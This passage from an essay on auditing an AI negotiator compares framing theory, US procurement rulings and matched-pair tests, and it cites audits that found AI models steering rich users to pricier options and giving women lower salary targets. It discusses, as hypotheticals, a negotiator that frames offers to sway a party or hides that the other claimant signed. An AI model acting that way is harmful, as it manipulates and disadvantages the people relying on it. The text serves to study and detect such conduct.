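McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, suggest another baseline. They argue that people often form preferences while choosing, using frames and defaults as evidence. In one experiment they describe, people who read that policymakers had made organ donation the default were more likely to infer that the policymakers favoured it. The auditor can compare such inferences with the facts even when B has no settled preference.

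Incomplete preferences also don't excuse the worst part of the negotiator's conduct. Once A has signed, holding out is worth an average of 63.3 million to B, far below the range of 76 to 84 million. Refusing 80 million is then a mistake by B's own values, and B makes it only because the negotiator hasn't told B that A has signed.

McKenzie and colleagues warn that choices which are reasonable separately can be bad in combination. They cite an experiment in which people's responses to a gain problem and a loss problem combined into a gamble that was worse than another available combination. Something similar can happen to two people. Together, the claimants can expect about 160 million if they make the same choice, but only 143.3 million if A signs and B holds out. The two letters together have then cost them more than 15 million, even if neither claimant has reason to complain about the wording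 of their own letter.

### The view that description should never matter

Tversky and Kahneman took a stricter view, arguing in 1986 that any theory of rational choice must include description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same decision. They considered it so basic that other theorists assumed it without stating it. On this view, if B would accept 80 million under one description and refuse it under another, at least one of those decisions is wrong, and the negotiator that chose the description has exploited a weakness.

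Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, defends a refined version, under which people may respond differently to two descriptions of the same thing only if they don't realise that it is the same and the difference they suspect would justify a different response. A student who doesn't know that Cicero and Tully were the same man may rate Cicero's speeches above Tully's without being irrational. A shopper who thinks a yellow dress fits better after learning the designer's name is irrational, because the name has no bearing on the fit. Fisher accepts that a speaker's choice of frame can convey relevant information, so the refined principle would count fewer responses as irrational than the original.

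Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, is less willing to excuse conflicting values. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez had argued that people can rationally want an outcome under one description but not under another. Fisher replied that the people in Bermúdez's examples know both descriptions refer to the same outcome, which undermines this defence of their preferences. B also knows that the amount is 80 million however the letter describes it.

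Tversky and Kahneman proposed testing whether two descriptions are equivalent by asking whether the person making the decision, after considering both, would regard them as describing the same problem. Kahneman and Tversky also reported that people who gave conflicting answers still wished to be consistent. An auditor could apply the test by showing each claimant the other's letter. If B then says that the offers are the same but that A's letter would have led B to sign, this is fairly strong evidence of unequal presentation.

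But people don't always want to be consistent. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1993 study of people whose answers to the disease problem had changed with the wording. In one experiment, 69% of them said afterwards that the two versions deserved the same answer, but in another only 47% did. McKenzie and colleagues asked their own participants about a doctor who could tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80% of people or that 20% remain sick. Just over half thought it would be in the patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's choice of wording. Arguments for and against description invariance made no significant difference to their answers. McKenzie and colleagues had not yet published these experiments in full, and they note that another team using a different method got rather different results.

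Fisher has a separate doubt about the test. People may interpret a description differently when they compare it with another than when they read it alone and decide, so their verdict after seeing both letters may not show how they understood the first one.

Much of this dispute is about whether the listener is rational, but the auditor is judging the speaker. If a patient is right to trust a doctor's choice of words, the doctor has a reason to choose them carefully. Similarly, if A reasonably takes the negotiator's wording as advice, a negotiator that gives B the opposite advice about the same offer has treated the two parties differently under either theory.

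### Equal understanding and tailored explanations

Two presentations could also count as equivalent if they leave the parties with an equally good understanding of the decision. Each claimant should know what the offer provides, what could happen in court, how similar claims have ended and how the other claimant's decision affects the odds. Under this standard, the negotiator may give different explanations to people who need them, and fails in its duty if it sends everyone a letter that only some can follow.

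The basketball research supports tailoring. In a second experiment, Leong and colleagues measured how much people knew about basketball and found that knowledgeable people responded much less to the difference between "made" and "missed", presumably because they already knew how typical players perform. These people were as susceptible as everyone else to the wording of a medical problem, so they weren't harder to influence in general. The first experiment found no significant link between knowledge and the effect of wording, but it relied on people rating their own knowledge in a single question.

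The letter that mentions only the lower settlement works the same way. A's lawyer compares it with what they already know, while B has nothing to compare it with. Identical wording therefore leaves B worse informed, and the negotiator can correct this only by telling B something it doesn't need to tell A. McKenzie and colleagues' 2018 paper supports this kind of help, recommending that people who design choices aim to help others decide well rather than to produce a particular decision.

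A negotiator could steer a party while appearing only to explain. In the bookshop experiment, chatbots tailored their case to the reader far more often for the books they were trying to sell. A negotiator might explain the risks of court to B at great length, citing B's lack of a lawyer, but leave out the chance of winning 110 million. To tell help from steering, the auditor can ask why the negotiator treated the parties differently. A gap in B's knowledge justifies an extra explanation, but a prediction that B will sign if frightened does not. However, a negotiator could easily give the first reason while acting on the second.

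Equal understanding also doesn't guarantee that two presentations will influence people equally. The claimants who received the differently worded letters each know about both settlements and could pass the same quiz about the offer, but DeKay's experiments with fully described options suggest that the wording may still affect them.

In the prospect-theory calculation, the comparisons moved the lowest acceptable offer by about 2.5 million. B lost an average of 16.7 million by not knowing that A had signed. On those figures, a negotiator that made sure both claimants understood their position would prevent most of the harm, even if its wording remained slightly uneven.

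### Exchanging the parties' identities

Suppose A and B exchanged identities and everything else about the negotiation stayed the same. The negotiator's treatment is invariant under an identity swap if each party would then have received the messages that the other actually received. A negotiator that meets this standard can use different words with different parties, but it must choose them by a rule that ignores who the parties are. It can answer B's question about tax, as long as it would have answered A the same way if A had asked.

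This standard deals well with favouritism. If the negotiator told A about the lower settlement because A belongs to a group that the company wants to keep happy, swapping the identities would change the messages. The auditor can't check this just by comparing the letters, because the standard depends on what the negotiator would have written if the identities had been swapped.

But a negotiator can divide people without regard to who they are. Suppose it mentions the lower settlement to whichever claimant writes first and the higher one to whichever writes second. A wrote first and heard about the lower settlement, but B would have heard the same in A's place, so the treatment is invariant. One claimant still ends up fighting alone. The company saves the same amount whichever claimant that is, so it has no reason to prefer one and could choose by coin toss.

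It is also unclear what counts as part of a party's identity. If the auditor swaps only the names, a negotiator that frightens people in debt will pass, because swapping names does not move the debts. It will also pass if the auditor swaps the debts too, because it frightens whichever party is in debt. To catch it, the auditor must first decide that debt is not a legitimate reason for different treatment, then change only the debt. A party's language, existing knowledge and questions seem to be legitimate reasons, but wealth, impatience and susceptibility to pressure do not.

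### Combining the standards

| Standard | Different facts | Different wording | Same letter, only A has a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | Not equivalent | Not equivalent | Equivalent |
| Logical equivalence | Not equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Information equivalence | Not equivalent | Probably not, if the claimants trust the negotiator | Equivalent |
| Equal effect | Not equivalent, if the comparisons work | Not equivalent, if the wording works | Probably not, since only B relies on the letter |
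| Equal understanding | Not equivalent | Equivalent | Not equivalent |
| Identity swap | Depends on why each claimant got that letter | Depends on why each claimant got that letter | Equivalent |

Only the equal-effect standard can rule out all three versions, but it requires the same response from people who want different things. Two of the standards work better together. The auditor could require that both claimants end up with the same accurate understanding of their position, and that both letters produce the same number of signatures among readers who already have that understanding.

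The first condition rules out the letters with different facts and the letter that only A's lawyer can put in context. The second rules out the difference in wording if it has an effect. A longer explanation for B remains acceptable, because an explanation that only informs should make no difference to someone who already knows its contents. B's taste for gambling doesn't count against the negotiator, since the same kinds of readers respond to both letters. Because the auditor compares the two letters with each other, nobody has to write a neutral one.

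The combination has a weakness that grows with the negotiator's skill. The auditor has to use stand-ins, because neither claimant can read both letters as if for the first time. A negotiator that knew B well might find a phrase that sways B and hardly anyone else. The stand-ins would then respond the same way to both letters, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the letters were equivalent.

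## How procurement law judges separate talks with bidders

The US government often talks privately with several rival companies before it buys something. A company that loses can ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an agency of Congress, to check whether the talks were fair. GAO has issued more than 2,000 decisions on complaints about such talks, according to *Competitive Negotiation Under The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (Edwards, 2026). It asks narrow questions that it can usually answer from the government's own files, rather than applying a general definition of equivalent presentation.

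### How a protest works

The buying agency publishes a request for proposals, which sets out what it wants and the criteria for choosing a winner. Bidders submit proposals, and evaluators write reports on the strengths, weaknesses and risks of each. The contracting officer, who runs the purchase, can then send the more promising bidders private questions about their own proposals. Procurement lawyers call these exchanges "discussions". The bidders revise their proposals, the evaluators assess the revisions, and an official picks the winner.

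When a losing bidder protests to GAO, the agency has to produce its record, including the evaluators' reports and the questions it sent to each company. Until then, a bidder normally knows only what the agency asked it, so claims of unequal discussions usually come up partway through a protest about something else, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Non-meaningful, Misleading, and Unequal Discussions* (2017).

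GAO's *Landscape Management System, Inc* (2026) restates the rule that discussions must be "meaningful, equitable, and not misleading". Meaningful discussions must identify the deficiencies and significant weaknesses that a bidder could reasonably fix. Equitable discussions need not be identical, because the agency tailors them to each proposal, but they may not favour one bidder. Morrison Foerster adds that if an agency gives one bidder more detail than the rules require, it must give the others a similar level of detail.

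GAO's ban on misleading bidders expressly covers how an agency words its questions. An agency may not use "the framing of a discussion question" to draw an answer that misses its actual concern. This idea of framing is narrower than the one psychologists use, because GAO asks whether the question directs the bidder to the real problem. A question that did so would probably pass even if the agency described the problem to one bidder as a possible loss and to another as a possible gain.

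### An upheld protest: phones for the 2020 census

In 2017, the Census Bureau ordered mobile devices and related services for its census takers from CDW Government (CDWG) for $283 million. AT&T had offered to do the work for $192 million, but the evaluators ranked CDWG's proposal higher on technical grounds. AT&T protested, and GAO upheld the complaint in *AT&T Corporation* (2017).

Both companies planned to use several mobile networks, and in their draft reports the evaluators raised a concern about bias in how each would choose between them. The public version of the decision omits many details, but a lawyer writing in SmallGovCon's *Protest Sustained* guesses that the bureau feared the supplier was too close to one network. The bureau then asked the two companies different questions.

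| | CDWG | AT&T |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' private concern | Bias in choosing networks | Bias in choosing networks |
| Question from the bureau | How would it ensure that its pre-negotiated rates were unbiased? | How would it include multiple networks? |
| Response | Heavily revised the passage on rates | Explained how it would pick the best network for each area |
| Evaluators' verdict | Risk eliminated | Answer lacking, because it did not address bias |

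Neither question looks improper by itself, but AT&T answered the question it was asked and lost credit for not answering the one put to CDWG. The bureau told GAO that it had been worried about CDWG's rates and AT&T's lack of detail, not about bias. GAO rejected this explanation because the bureau's documents contradicted it. Since the bureau was concerned about bias in both proposals and had raised that concern with CDWG, it had to raise it with AT&T too.

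GAO also found that the bureau had documented its reasons poorly. The reports conflicted on whether the risk in AT&T's use of several networks had never existed, had gone away or could be reduced, yet the official who chose CDWG cited that risk. GAO holds that an agency with inadequate records bears the risk that its decision will look unsupported.

GAO recommended that the bureau reopen the competition, but it never did. AT&T agreed to become CDWG's subcontractor, and the Commerce Department, the bureau's parent department, told GAO that this made the recommendation moot, according to Washington Technology's *AT&T to join Census mobile device efforts* (2017). So nobody found out whether AT&T would have won if it had been asked a fair question.

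### A denied protest: air cargo pallets

GAO's *Wolverine Tube Inc. d/b/a Wolverine Industries* (2022) concerns an Air Force contract for about 118,000 cargo pallets. The Air Force first chose Wolverine, which offered a price of $184.6 million against AAR's $195.8 million. After AAR protested, the Air Force reopened discussions. AAR's price fell to $173.5 million, Wolverine's final price was $190.4 million, and the Air Force chose AAR.

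Wolverine argued that only unequal or misleading talks, or hidden criteria, could explain why the two prices had moved in opposite directions. GAO replied that different results don't by themselves show different treatment, and examined what the Air Force had told each company.

Most of the argument was about one item, the set-up costs of production. Wolverine had priced these at $17.4 million, while AAR's price was $100,000. The Air Force compared each bidder's price with the average and queried any price more than 20% above it, or about $8.8 million for this item. It told Wolverine that its price "appeared to be high when compared to other offerors". Wolverine confirmed the figure. A week later the Air Force wrote that the price still appeared high and asked for an explanation, and Wolverine cut it to $14.8 million.

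Wolverine complained that "high" did not convey how large the gap was. GAO answered that an agency need only direct a bidder to the problem and may not reveal a competitor's price. Wolverine also complained that the Air Force had repeatedly questioned Wolverine's high price but had never asked AAR about its remarkably low one. GAO found a reason for the difference in the request for proposals, which provided for a check on whether prices were too high but not on whether they were unrealistically low.

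The last complaint was about the Air Force's request for final offers, which told both companies to consider "the effects of COVID-19, if any". Wolverine raised its total price and AAR left its own unchanged. Wolverine said the sentence had misled it into the increase. GAO called the language innocuous and said that Wolverine had made a business decision it later regretted. It also rejected the claim of unequal treatment on this point, because both companies had received the same words.

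### What a bidder should have understood

Some protests concern what a company inferred from an agency's question. In a 2018 case excerpted in Wifcon's *FAR 15.306 (d)(3)*, the agency asked the bidder CACI for bigger discounts in two years, and CACI concluded that it could not change its prices for the others. CACI also said that its rival had received broader questions. GAO considered CACI's inference unreasonable, because bidders may generally revise any part of a proposal once discussions open, and CACI could have asked. GAO protects a bidder who draws a conclusion from an agency's choice of topic only if the conclusion was reasonable.

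The 2026 decision shows how GAO judges this from documents. Landscape Management System (LMS) was bidding to handle hazardous waste for the Navy on Guam. Bidders could use up to two pages to describe their approach to safety, and LMS had used both. The Navy told LMS that its description lacked the standards it used to measure its safety system. LMS added two pages on these standards and removed nothing. The evaluators ignored the extra pages and found the proposal unacceptable.

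LMS said the Navy had misled it by explaining in a notice how to number additional pages. But the Navy had also stated in that notice that the original page limits still applied. Elsewhere in its revisions, LMS had correctly crossed out old pages and inserted replacements, so GAO concluded that LMS had understood the instructions.

LMS also accused the Navy of coaching the winner, NOREAS, by e-mailing it to ask for its prices in a new spreadsheet. The Navy's contract specialist declared that she had phoned LMS with the same request. The e-mail log supported her, showing that LMS sent its prices at 10:57 and again at 11:40. LMS acknowledged that the second version added unit prices. GAO could reconstruct the substance of the call because it concerned something as concrete as a spreadsheet, but the timestamps could not have shown whether she sounded encouraging.

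### The requirement of prejudice

To win its protest, a bidder that proves unequal discussions must also show prejudice. It must establish a reasonable possibility that the agency's errors harmed it, meaning that without them it would have had a substantial chance of winning. In the census case, GAO could not say whether AT&T would have addressed the concern about bias, or whether the bureau would then have preferred AT&T's cheaper proposal. It resolved those doubts in AT&T's favour.

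Wolverine failed this test as well. The Air Force had rated the two companies equal on everything except price, so Wolverine needed a total below AAR's $173.5 million. It never said that better discussions would have led it to bid that low, and even if it had charged nothing for the disputed set-up costs, its total would have been $175.6 million. GAO contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company's president declared that the company could and would have underbid the winner.

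This standard suits framing fairly well, because nobody can prove what a party would have done after reading a different letter. In the two-claimant example, B's choice was so close that a reasonable possibility of harm would be easy to show. But under this requirement, unequal treatment is also excused if it made no difference, such as a slanted letter about an offer B would have accepted anyway. An auditor can sensibly use prejudice to decide who deserves a remedy, but shouldn't use it to judge whether the negotiator behaved fairly.

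### Whether the 2025 rewrite changed the rule

The main rules for these talks are in part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government began rewriting after an executive order in April 2025. An interim text of part 15 took effect at the General Services Administration on November 3, 2025, under a memorandum by Koses (2025), *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*. *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), reports that virtually all agencies now follow such interim texts. The council in charge of the regulation proposed a permanent version on September 18, 2026, but did not say when it would become final.

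The new text replaces "discussions" with "negotiations". As quoted in Edwards and Nash's *FAR Part 15 Is (Almost) Overhauled* (2026), it requires contracting officers to negotiate with every responsible bidder still in contention. They must "tailor the negotiation to the offeror's proposal" and raise at least "any deficiencies or significant weaknesses". They may then negotiate further with one bidder, and doing so "does not obligate contracting officers to have further negotiations with any other offerors". They must give every remaining bidder the same amount of time to revise its proposal.

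The permission to go back to one bidder is new. Under the old rules, Morrison Foerster explained, an agency that followed up with one company about an unresolved problem had to treat the others the same way. SmallGovCon's *FAR 2.0 Update* suggests that the new text could undercut complaints about unequal discussions. An agency could now hold a second round with the bidder it prefers and cite the regulation in its defence.

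The ban on misleading bidders seems safer. The proposed rule would still require meaningful negotiations, according to National Law Review's *5 FAR Overhaul Changes Government Contractors Should Watch* (2026). The old part 15 also prohibited conduct that "favors one offeror over another", but GAO has applied that principle outside part 15 too. The census order came under a different part of the regulation, with no specific requirements for discussions, and GAO still applied the principle to it.

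It is not yet clear how GAO will read the new wording. Edwards points out that the statutes still say "discussions" and that GAO has long used the two words interchangeably, so the change of term may mean little. The LMS decision doesn't settle the question, because the Navy issued its request for proposals in December 2024, before the rewrite began.

### What carries over to an AI negotiator

GAO's method in the census case would also work well for auditing the negotiator. GAO compared each question with what the evaluators had privately written about that bidder. Comparing the questions with each other would have shown only that they differed, as tailored questions should. If the negotiator had recorded its own estimate of each claim, an auditor could compare that estimate with what it told the claimant. If it valued both claims equally, the auditor could ask why it told each claimant about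 a different earlier settlement.

The Air Force could justify asking about high prices and not low ones because it had published its criteria before the talks began. An AI negotiator's operator could likewise state in advance what would justify telling parties different things. GAO also counts gaps in the record against the agency that should have kept it, and an operator whose logs are missing could face the same presumption.

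The evaluators' reports are harder to replace. Officials wrote them to choose a supplier, before anyone had protested, and the reports made the bureau's later explanation unconvincing. An AI negotiator may leave no comparable account of its reasons, or may write one with an auditor in mind. Human evaluations could become less common in procurement too. As of October 2026, no federal acquisition rule governed how agencies use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

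GAO also depends on losing bidders to bring cases. These bidders are few and have lawyers, and a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars gives them a reason to search the record. A negotiator that deals with 10,000 claimants may never face a complaint from someone able to search the record, and the claimants it treats worse may not notice, as in Anthropic's staff market.

The biggest difference is in what the negotiator can foresee. GAO leaves the content of discussions largely to the agency's judgement and treats a bidder's response to an innocuous sentence as the bidder's own choice. That is reasonable when the official can't predict the response any better than the bidder can. But if an AI negotiator had predicted that the sentence about COVID-19 would lead Wolverine to raise its price and AAR to leave its price alone, it could have sent the same two letters the Air Force sent,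 and under GAO's reasoning the identical wording would have been a defence. Nothing suggests that the Air Force expected these reactions.

Remedies may not transfer either. In the Guam case, the Navy discovered that a formatting request had let only one bidder expand its proposal, from 32 pages to 50. The Navy conceded that this was unequal and corrected it by evaluating the 32-page version. GAO accepted this unusual attempt to "unring a bell", but Claimant B can't go back to how it thought before hearing about the 110 million.

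Strict review also discourages useful discussion. Edwards describes how contracting officers learned to avoid protests by holding no discussions, or by telling bidders what was wrong with their proposals but not how to fix it. Some read their comments aloud from a memorandum and took questions only in writing. An AI negotiator that talked to claimants this way would have few chances to steer them, but it would also be of little help to a claimant who had no lawyer and needed the offer explained.

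## Testing with matched parties and swapped identities

In the census case, AT&T and CDWG had submitted different proposals, so GAO had to work out from the files whether the proposals explained the different questions. An auditor who can send its own parties to the negotiator can avoid this difficulty with a matched-pair test, using two parties that differ in only one relevant respect and comparing how the negotiator treats them. If the negotiator is an AI, the auditor can also swap identities directly by running the same request again with only the party's identity or profile changed. Both methods test only the identity-swap standard of equivalent presentation.

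### How to run a test

Suppose an auditor suspects that the company's negotiator favours claimants from one region over those from another. The test would run as follows:

1. Decide what may justify different treatment, such as a claimant's language or questions.
2. Build matched claimants. Two profiles have the same injury, evidence, prospects in court and offer of 80 million, and differ only in region. The auditor writes many such pairs, in case one has a peculiarity that affects the result.
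3. Choose the measures before seeing any conversations. They might include which earlier settlement the negotiator mentions, how many caveats it attaches to signing, and whether it reveals that another claimant has signed.
4. Randomise everything else that could matter, such as who writes first and how each claimant phrases the opening message.
5. Run the conversations, each from a fresh start so that the negotiator can't remember the last one.
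6. Remove the names and regions from the transcripts, score them, and compare the two groups.
7. Correct the results for the number of comparisons.

If the claimants' replies follow a fixed script, the two claimants stay alike, but the conversation soon stops making sense. A language model can write the replies instead, but it might plead more when it plays someone from a poor region, and the negotiator would then be responding to the pleading rather than the region. The auditor can prevent this by not telling the model which region the claimant is from and adding the region to the messages afterwards.

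The correction at the end matters because every extra measure adds a chance of a false alarm. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the negotiator treats both groups alike. With 20 independent measures and no real difference, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 64%.

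The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of measures, so with 20 measures each would need a p-value below 0.0025. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/20, the next with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. The auditor reports every difference up to the last one that passes, and can expect no more than about 5% of them to be false alarms. That is good enough for deciding where to look next, but an auditor who wants to accuse an operator of something specific should use Bonferroni.

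### Matching people and matching text

The economist James Heckman criticised studies that rely on actors because two human testers never differ in only one respect. Actors hired from each region would also differ in voice and temperament. Hanson, Hawley and colleagues (2016), in *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, avoided this problem by e-mailing two inquiries to each mortgage salesperson in a national US sample. They used names from birth and census records to suggest that a client was Black or white.

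Two identical e-mails would have looked suspicious, so Hanson and colleagues assembled each one from randomly chosen phrases. They used five greetings, for example, and never sent the same salesperson the same greeting twice. Because the phrasing was random, it couldn't consistently favour one group.

On net, 1.8% of the salespeople answered the white client and ignored the Black one. Hanson and colleagues also varied the clients' credit scores, and found that a Black name affected the chance of a reply about as much as a credit score 71 points lower. An auditor of the negotiator could likewise vary the strength of the claim as well as the region. The importance of a bias is easier to judge when it can be compared to something familiar, for example if coming from the wrong region has the same effect as losing a key witness.

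### Visits to 50 bank branches

Testers can learn more from conversations in person than from e-mails. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, and the Department of Justice sent pairs of testers to ask banks about small-business loans. According to the CFPB's *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024), one Black tester and one white tester of the same sex visited each of 50 large-bank branches, several days apart, in two counties, one in New York and one in Virginia.

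The testers posed as business owners with good credit who wanted to borrow less than $100,000. Their profiles differed slightly to avoid detection, and the differences always favoured the Black tester. The testers secretly recorded the visits and answered a survey of more than 70 questions straight afterwards. The researchers had chosen their main measures before they saw any data.

| Measure | White testers | Black testers | p-value |
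|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging and discouraging actions (0–16, higher is better) | 9.56 | 8.80 | 0.03 |
| How encouraged the tester felt (1–7) | 5.79 | 5.19 | 0.04 |
| Banker discussed a product the tester asked for | 98% | 94% | 0.16 |
| Banker discussed another product | 39% | 59% | 0.02 |
| Polite actions on arrival and departure (0–6) | 4.30 | 4.32 | 0.47 |
| Rating of the service (2–8) | 6.79 | 6.31 | 0.08 |
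| Rating of the banker (1–7) | 6.17 | 5.66 | 0.03 |
| Items of information requested (0–16) | 4.81 | 4.75 | 0.43 |
| Rating of how much information they discussed (1–4) | 2.73 | 2.65 | 0.23 |
| Bank followed up afterwards | 27% | 33% | 0.19 |

The CFPB concluded that Black testers were treated worse in encouragement to apply and in the products discussed, two of the four areas it studied. Some of these products, such as credit cards and loans secured on the owner's home, tend to suit a business less well than the loans the testers had requested. Results on customer service were mixed, and the information that bankers requested did not differ significantly.

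No single row of the table is strong evidence. The CFPB reported these p-values without correcting for ten comparisons, and none would be significant after either correction. It also counted only differences in the direction it had predicted, and counting both directions would roughly double the p-values. Still, chance alone would seldom put four of ten measures below 0.05, so the evidence that the banks treated the groups differently is stronger than the evidence for any particular difference.

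The CFPB supported the general conclusion with a count of 62 survey items, of which 48 favoured the white testers, ten favoured the Black testers and four showed no difference. When it ignored differences of ten percentage points or less, the count was 18 to two. Its calculation exaggerates the certainty because it treats the items as independent. One friendly banker can improve a tester's answers to a dozen questions.

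On one of these items, bankers told 40% of white testers but only 23% of Black testers that the bank was interested in their application. That looks like a large gap, but in two independent groups of this size, chance would produce one at least as large about 8% of the time. (The appendix prints a p-value of 0.39, which looks like a misprint, since for many items that column roughly repeats the white testers' average.)

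The white tester felt more encouraged in 18 pairs, the Black tester did in 16, and the two gave equal ratings in 13. The averages differed mainly because the gaps that favoured white testers were larger. In one pair, the same banker told the white tester that he qualified for a loan and told the Black tester, who had a similar business and credit record, that he didn't. An auditor who saw only that pair would think it proved bias against Black customers, but might conclude the opposite from a different pair.

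The CFPB warned against applying the results to the whole market or to any one bank, because it had tested at most four branches of each bank in a county. It also used only well-qualified borrowers, although earlier research had found more discrimination against borrowers who barely qualify. An auditor of the negotiator should include claimants for whom 80 million is a close decision, because those are the claimants a slanted letter can sway.

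### The current US rule on discouraging applicants

The difference in encouragement wouldn't necessarily break the law. In April 2026, the CFPB narrowed the relevant rule in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule used to cover any discouraging acts or practices, as Mondaq's *CFPB Significantly Revises Equal Credit Opportunity Act Rule, Regulation B* explains. It now covers only spoken or written statements that a lender knows or should know would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms than others get. It no longer focuses on statements that merely create a negative impression, according to the CFPB's online summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*. Encouraging words meant for one group don't count as discouraging another.

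The CFPB also removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could count as discrimination because of its results. It argued in the Federal Register that the Act's wording doesn't refer to effects. But lenders still may not treat people differently because of race in any aspect of a credit transaction, according to the commentary quoted in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. A bank that is warmer to white customers because they are white could therefore break the law even if it says nothing discouraging to Black customers.

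The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and was still in force in early November (Legal 500, *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments*, 2026). Two lawsuits challenge it. In the first, the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the two sides will file written arguments until January 12, 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*). Two other organisations filed the second on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

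### Thirteen AI models and 32 invented users

Researchers can test an AI system with swapped identities far more often than anyone could visit a bank. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran about 325,000 trials on 13 models acting as personal shopping assistants. Invented users asked for a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan or a doctoral programme in computer science. For each request, every user had the same 200 options at the same prices, and the model recommended five. The model could therefore treat users differently only by choosing which options to show them, much as a negotiator with fixed terms can treat parties differently only in how it presents those terms.

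The 32 users covered every combination of five attributes with two values each: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. All were called Alex. The users formed 16 matched pairs, in which one was rich, the other was poor, and the remaining four attributes were the same. Priyanshu and colleagues defined the gap between rich and poor users as

Δ = E[p(r) | finances high] − E[p(r) | finances low]

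Here r is the set of five recommendations, p(r) is their average price, and E is the average over users and trials. A gap of zero would mean that rich and poor users saw equally expensive options on average.

When the models could look up a user's whole profile, the gap for flights ranged from $13 with GPT-5-nano to $198 with Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody had told the models to take wealth into account. Eight of the 13 models recommended significantly more expensive options to rich users in every area where their results were usable. The table shows the flight gap for three of the models.

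| What the model could see | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole profile | $92 | $198 | $177 |
| Profile without finances | −$1 | $4 | $17 |
| Profile without employment | $123 | $224 | $197 |
| Subject lines of ten e-mails | $0 | −$2 | −$1 |
| Any two of the e-mails | $149 | $248 | $175 |
| All ten e-mails | $41 | $59 | $91 |

Hiding the financial data nearly eliminated the gap for flights, which then ranged from −$11 to $17 across all 13 models. Showing the models only the subject lines served as a check on the method, because these were the same for rich and poor users. The gaps then ranged from −$11 to $6, which is roughly the variation that chance alone produces.

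Hiding other attributes often made the gap larger. With GPT-5.5, hiding employment raised the gap for insurance from $122 to $171 a month. Models could also infer wealth from a user's e-mails, and the gap was often larger when they could open only two of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always opened the two about money. An operator therefore can't assume that deleting the income field will make its negotiator treat claimants alike.

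To test for significance, Priyanshu and colleagues took the difference in price within each of the 16 pairs. If finances had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. They tried all 65,536 ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the 16 differences and counted how often the average was at least as far from zero as the observed average. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across models and areas.

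The sample size for this method is 16 pairs, regardless of the number of trials. Running the same users thousands of times gives a precise result for those users but provides little evidence about anyone else. An auditor with a fixed budget should generally write more profiles instead of running more trials on a few.

A rich traveller may want a better seat, so a gap in the price of recommended flights doesn't prove that a model served anyone badly. Requests for the cheapest flight provide clearer evidence. In response to these, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, while the gap was about $20 with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Giving a numerical price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, which suggests that precise instructions constrain a model better than general ones.

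The trials used simple, invented users at opposite extremes, such as one with $847,000 in capital gains and one earning $31,400. Each made a single request, so the trials can't show whether a gap would grow or shrink over a long negotiation. Five of the 39 combinations of model and area were unusable because the model often made up options that weren't in the catalogue.

### Salary advice for women and men

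*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) examined advice on what to ask for in a job negotiation, using 86,000 queries in two stages. In 6,000 open-ended queries, candidates of the same age and occupation said they were a man or a woman and asked for advice. The models suggested salaries averaging $2,408 higher for men and stressed different terms for men and women. Advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support, and advice to men contained 89% of the mentions of working with clients.

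An auditor who searches thousands of answers for differences will find some by chance. Born and colleagues therefore used the first stage to draw up a list of 25 terms, registered their predictions, and tested them on 80,000 new queries. This time only names and pronouns indicated gender. Four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, recommended a target salary and ranked the 25 terms by priority.

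All four models set higher targets for men. The difference ranged from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the average of $5,820 describes none of them well. The models also ranked the terms differently for men and women. The odds of a high ranking for women were 2.32 times those for men on remote or hybrid work, 2.26 times on parental leave, and 0.61 times on shares and stock options. After a Bonferroni correction, the rankings differed significantly for 24 of the 25 terms.

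A user would find the difference in emphasis harder to notice than the difference in salary, because each piece of advice is reasonable by itself. A woman advised to ask for parental leave has no reason to suspect that a man with the same qualifications would have heard about share options.

Born and colleagues argue that applying a group's average to an individual is a form of discrimination even if the average is accurate, and that the candidates had said nothing about their preferences. They are replying to the possible objection that the models were predicting what people want, since women may on average care more about flexible hours. An auditor should settle this question when deciding what may justify different treatment, because otherwise the operator will raise it after seeing the results.

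The audit didn't measure whether people followed the advice or ended up with lower salaries. It covered US jobs in English, and the second stage used only stereotypically white names, which can also suggest age and class. Developers update their models often, so the results for one version may not hold for the next.

### A negotiator with no favourite

All three audits test whether one group does worse on average. They would miss a negotiator that tosses a coin to decide which claimant hears about the lower settlement and which hears about the higher one, because claimants in both regions would hear each figure equally often.

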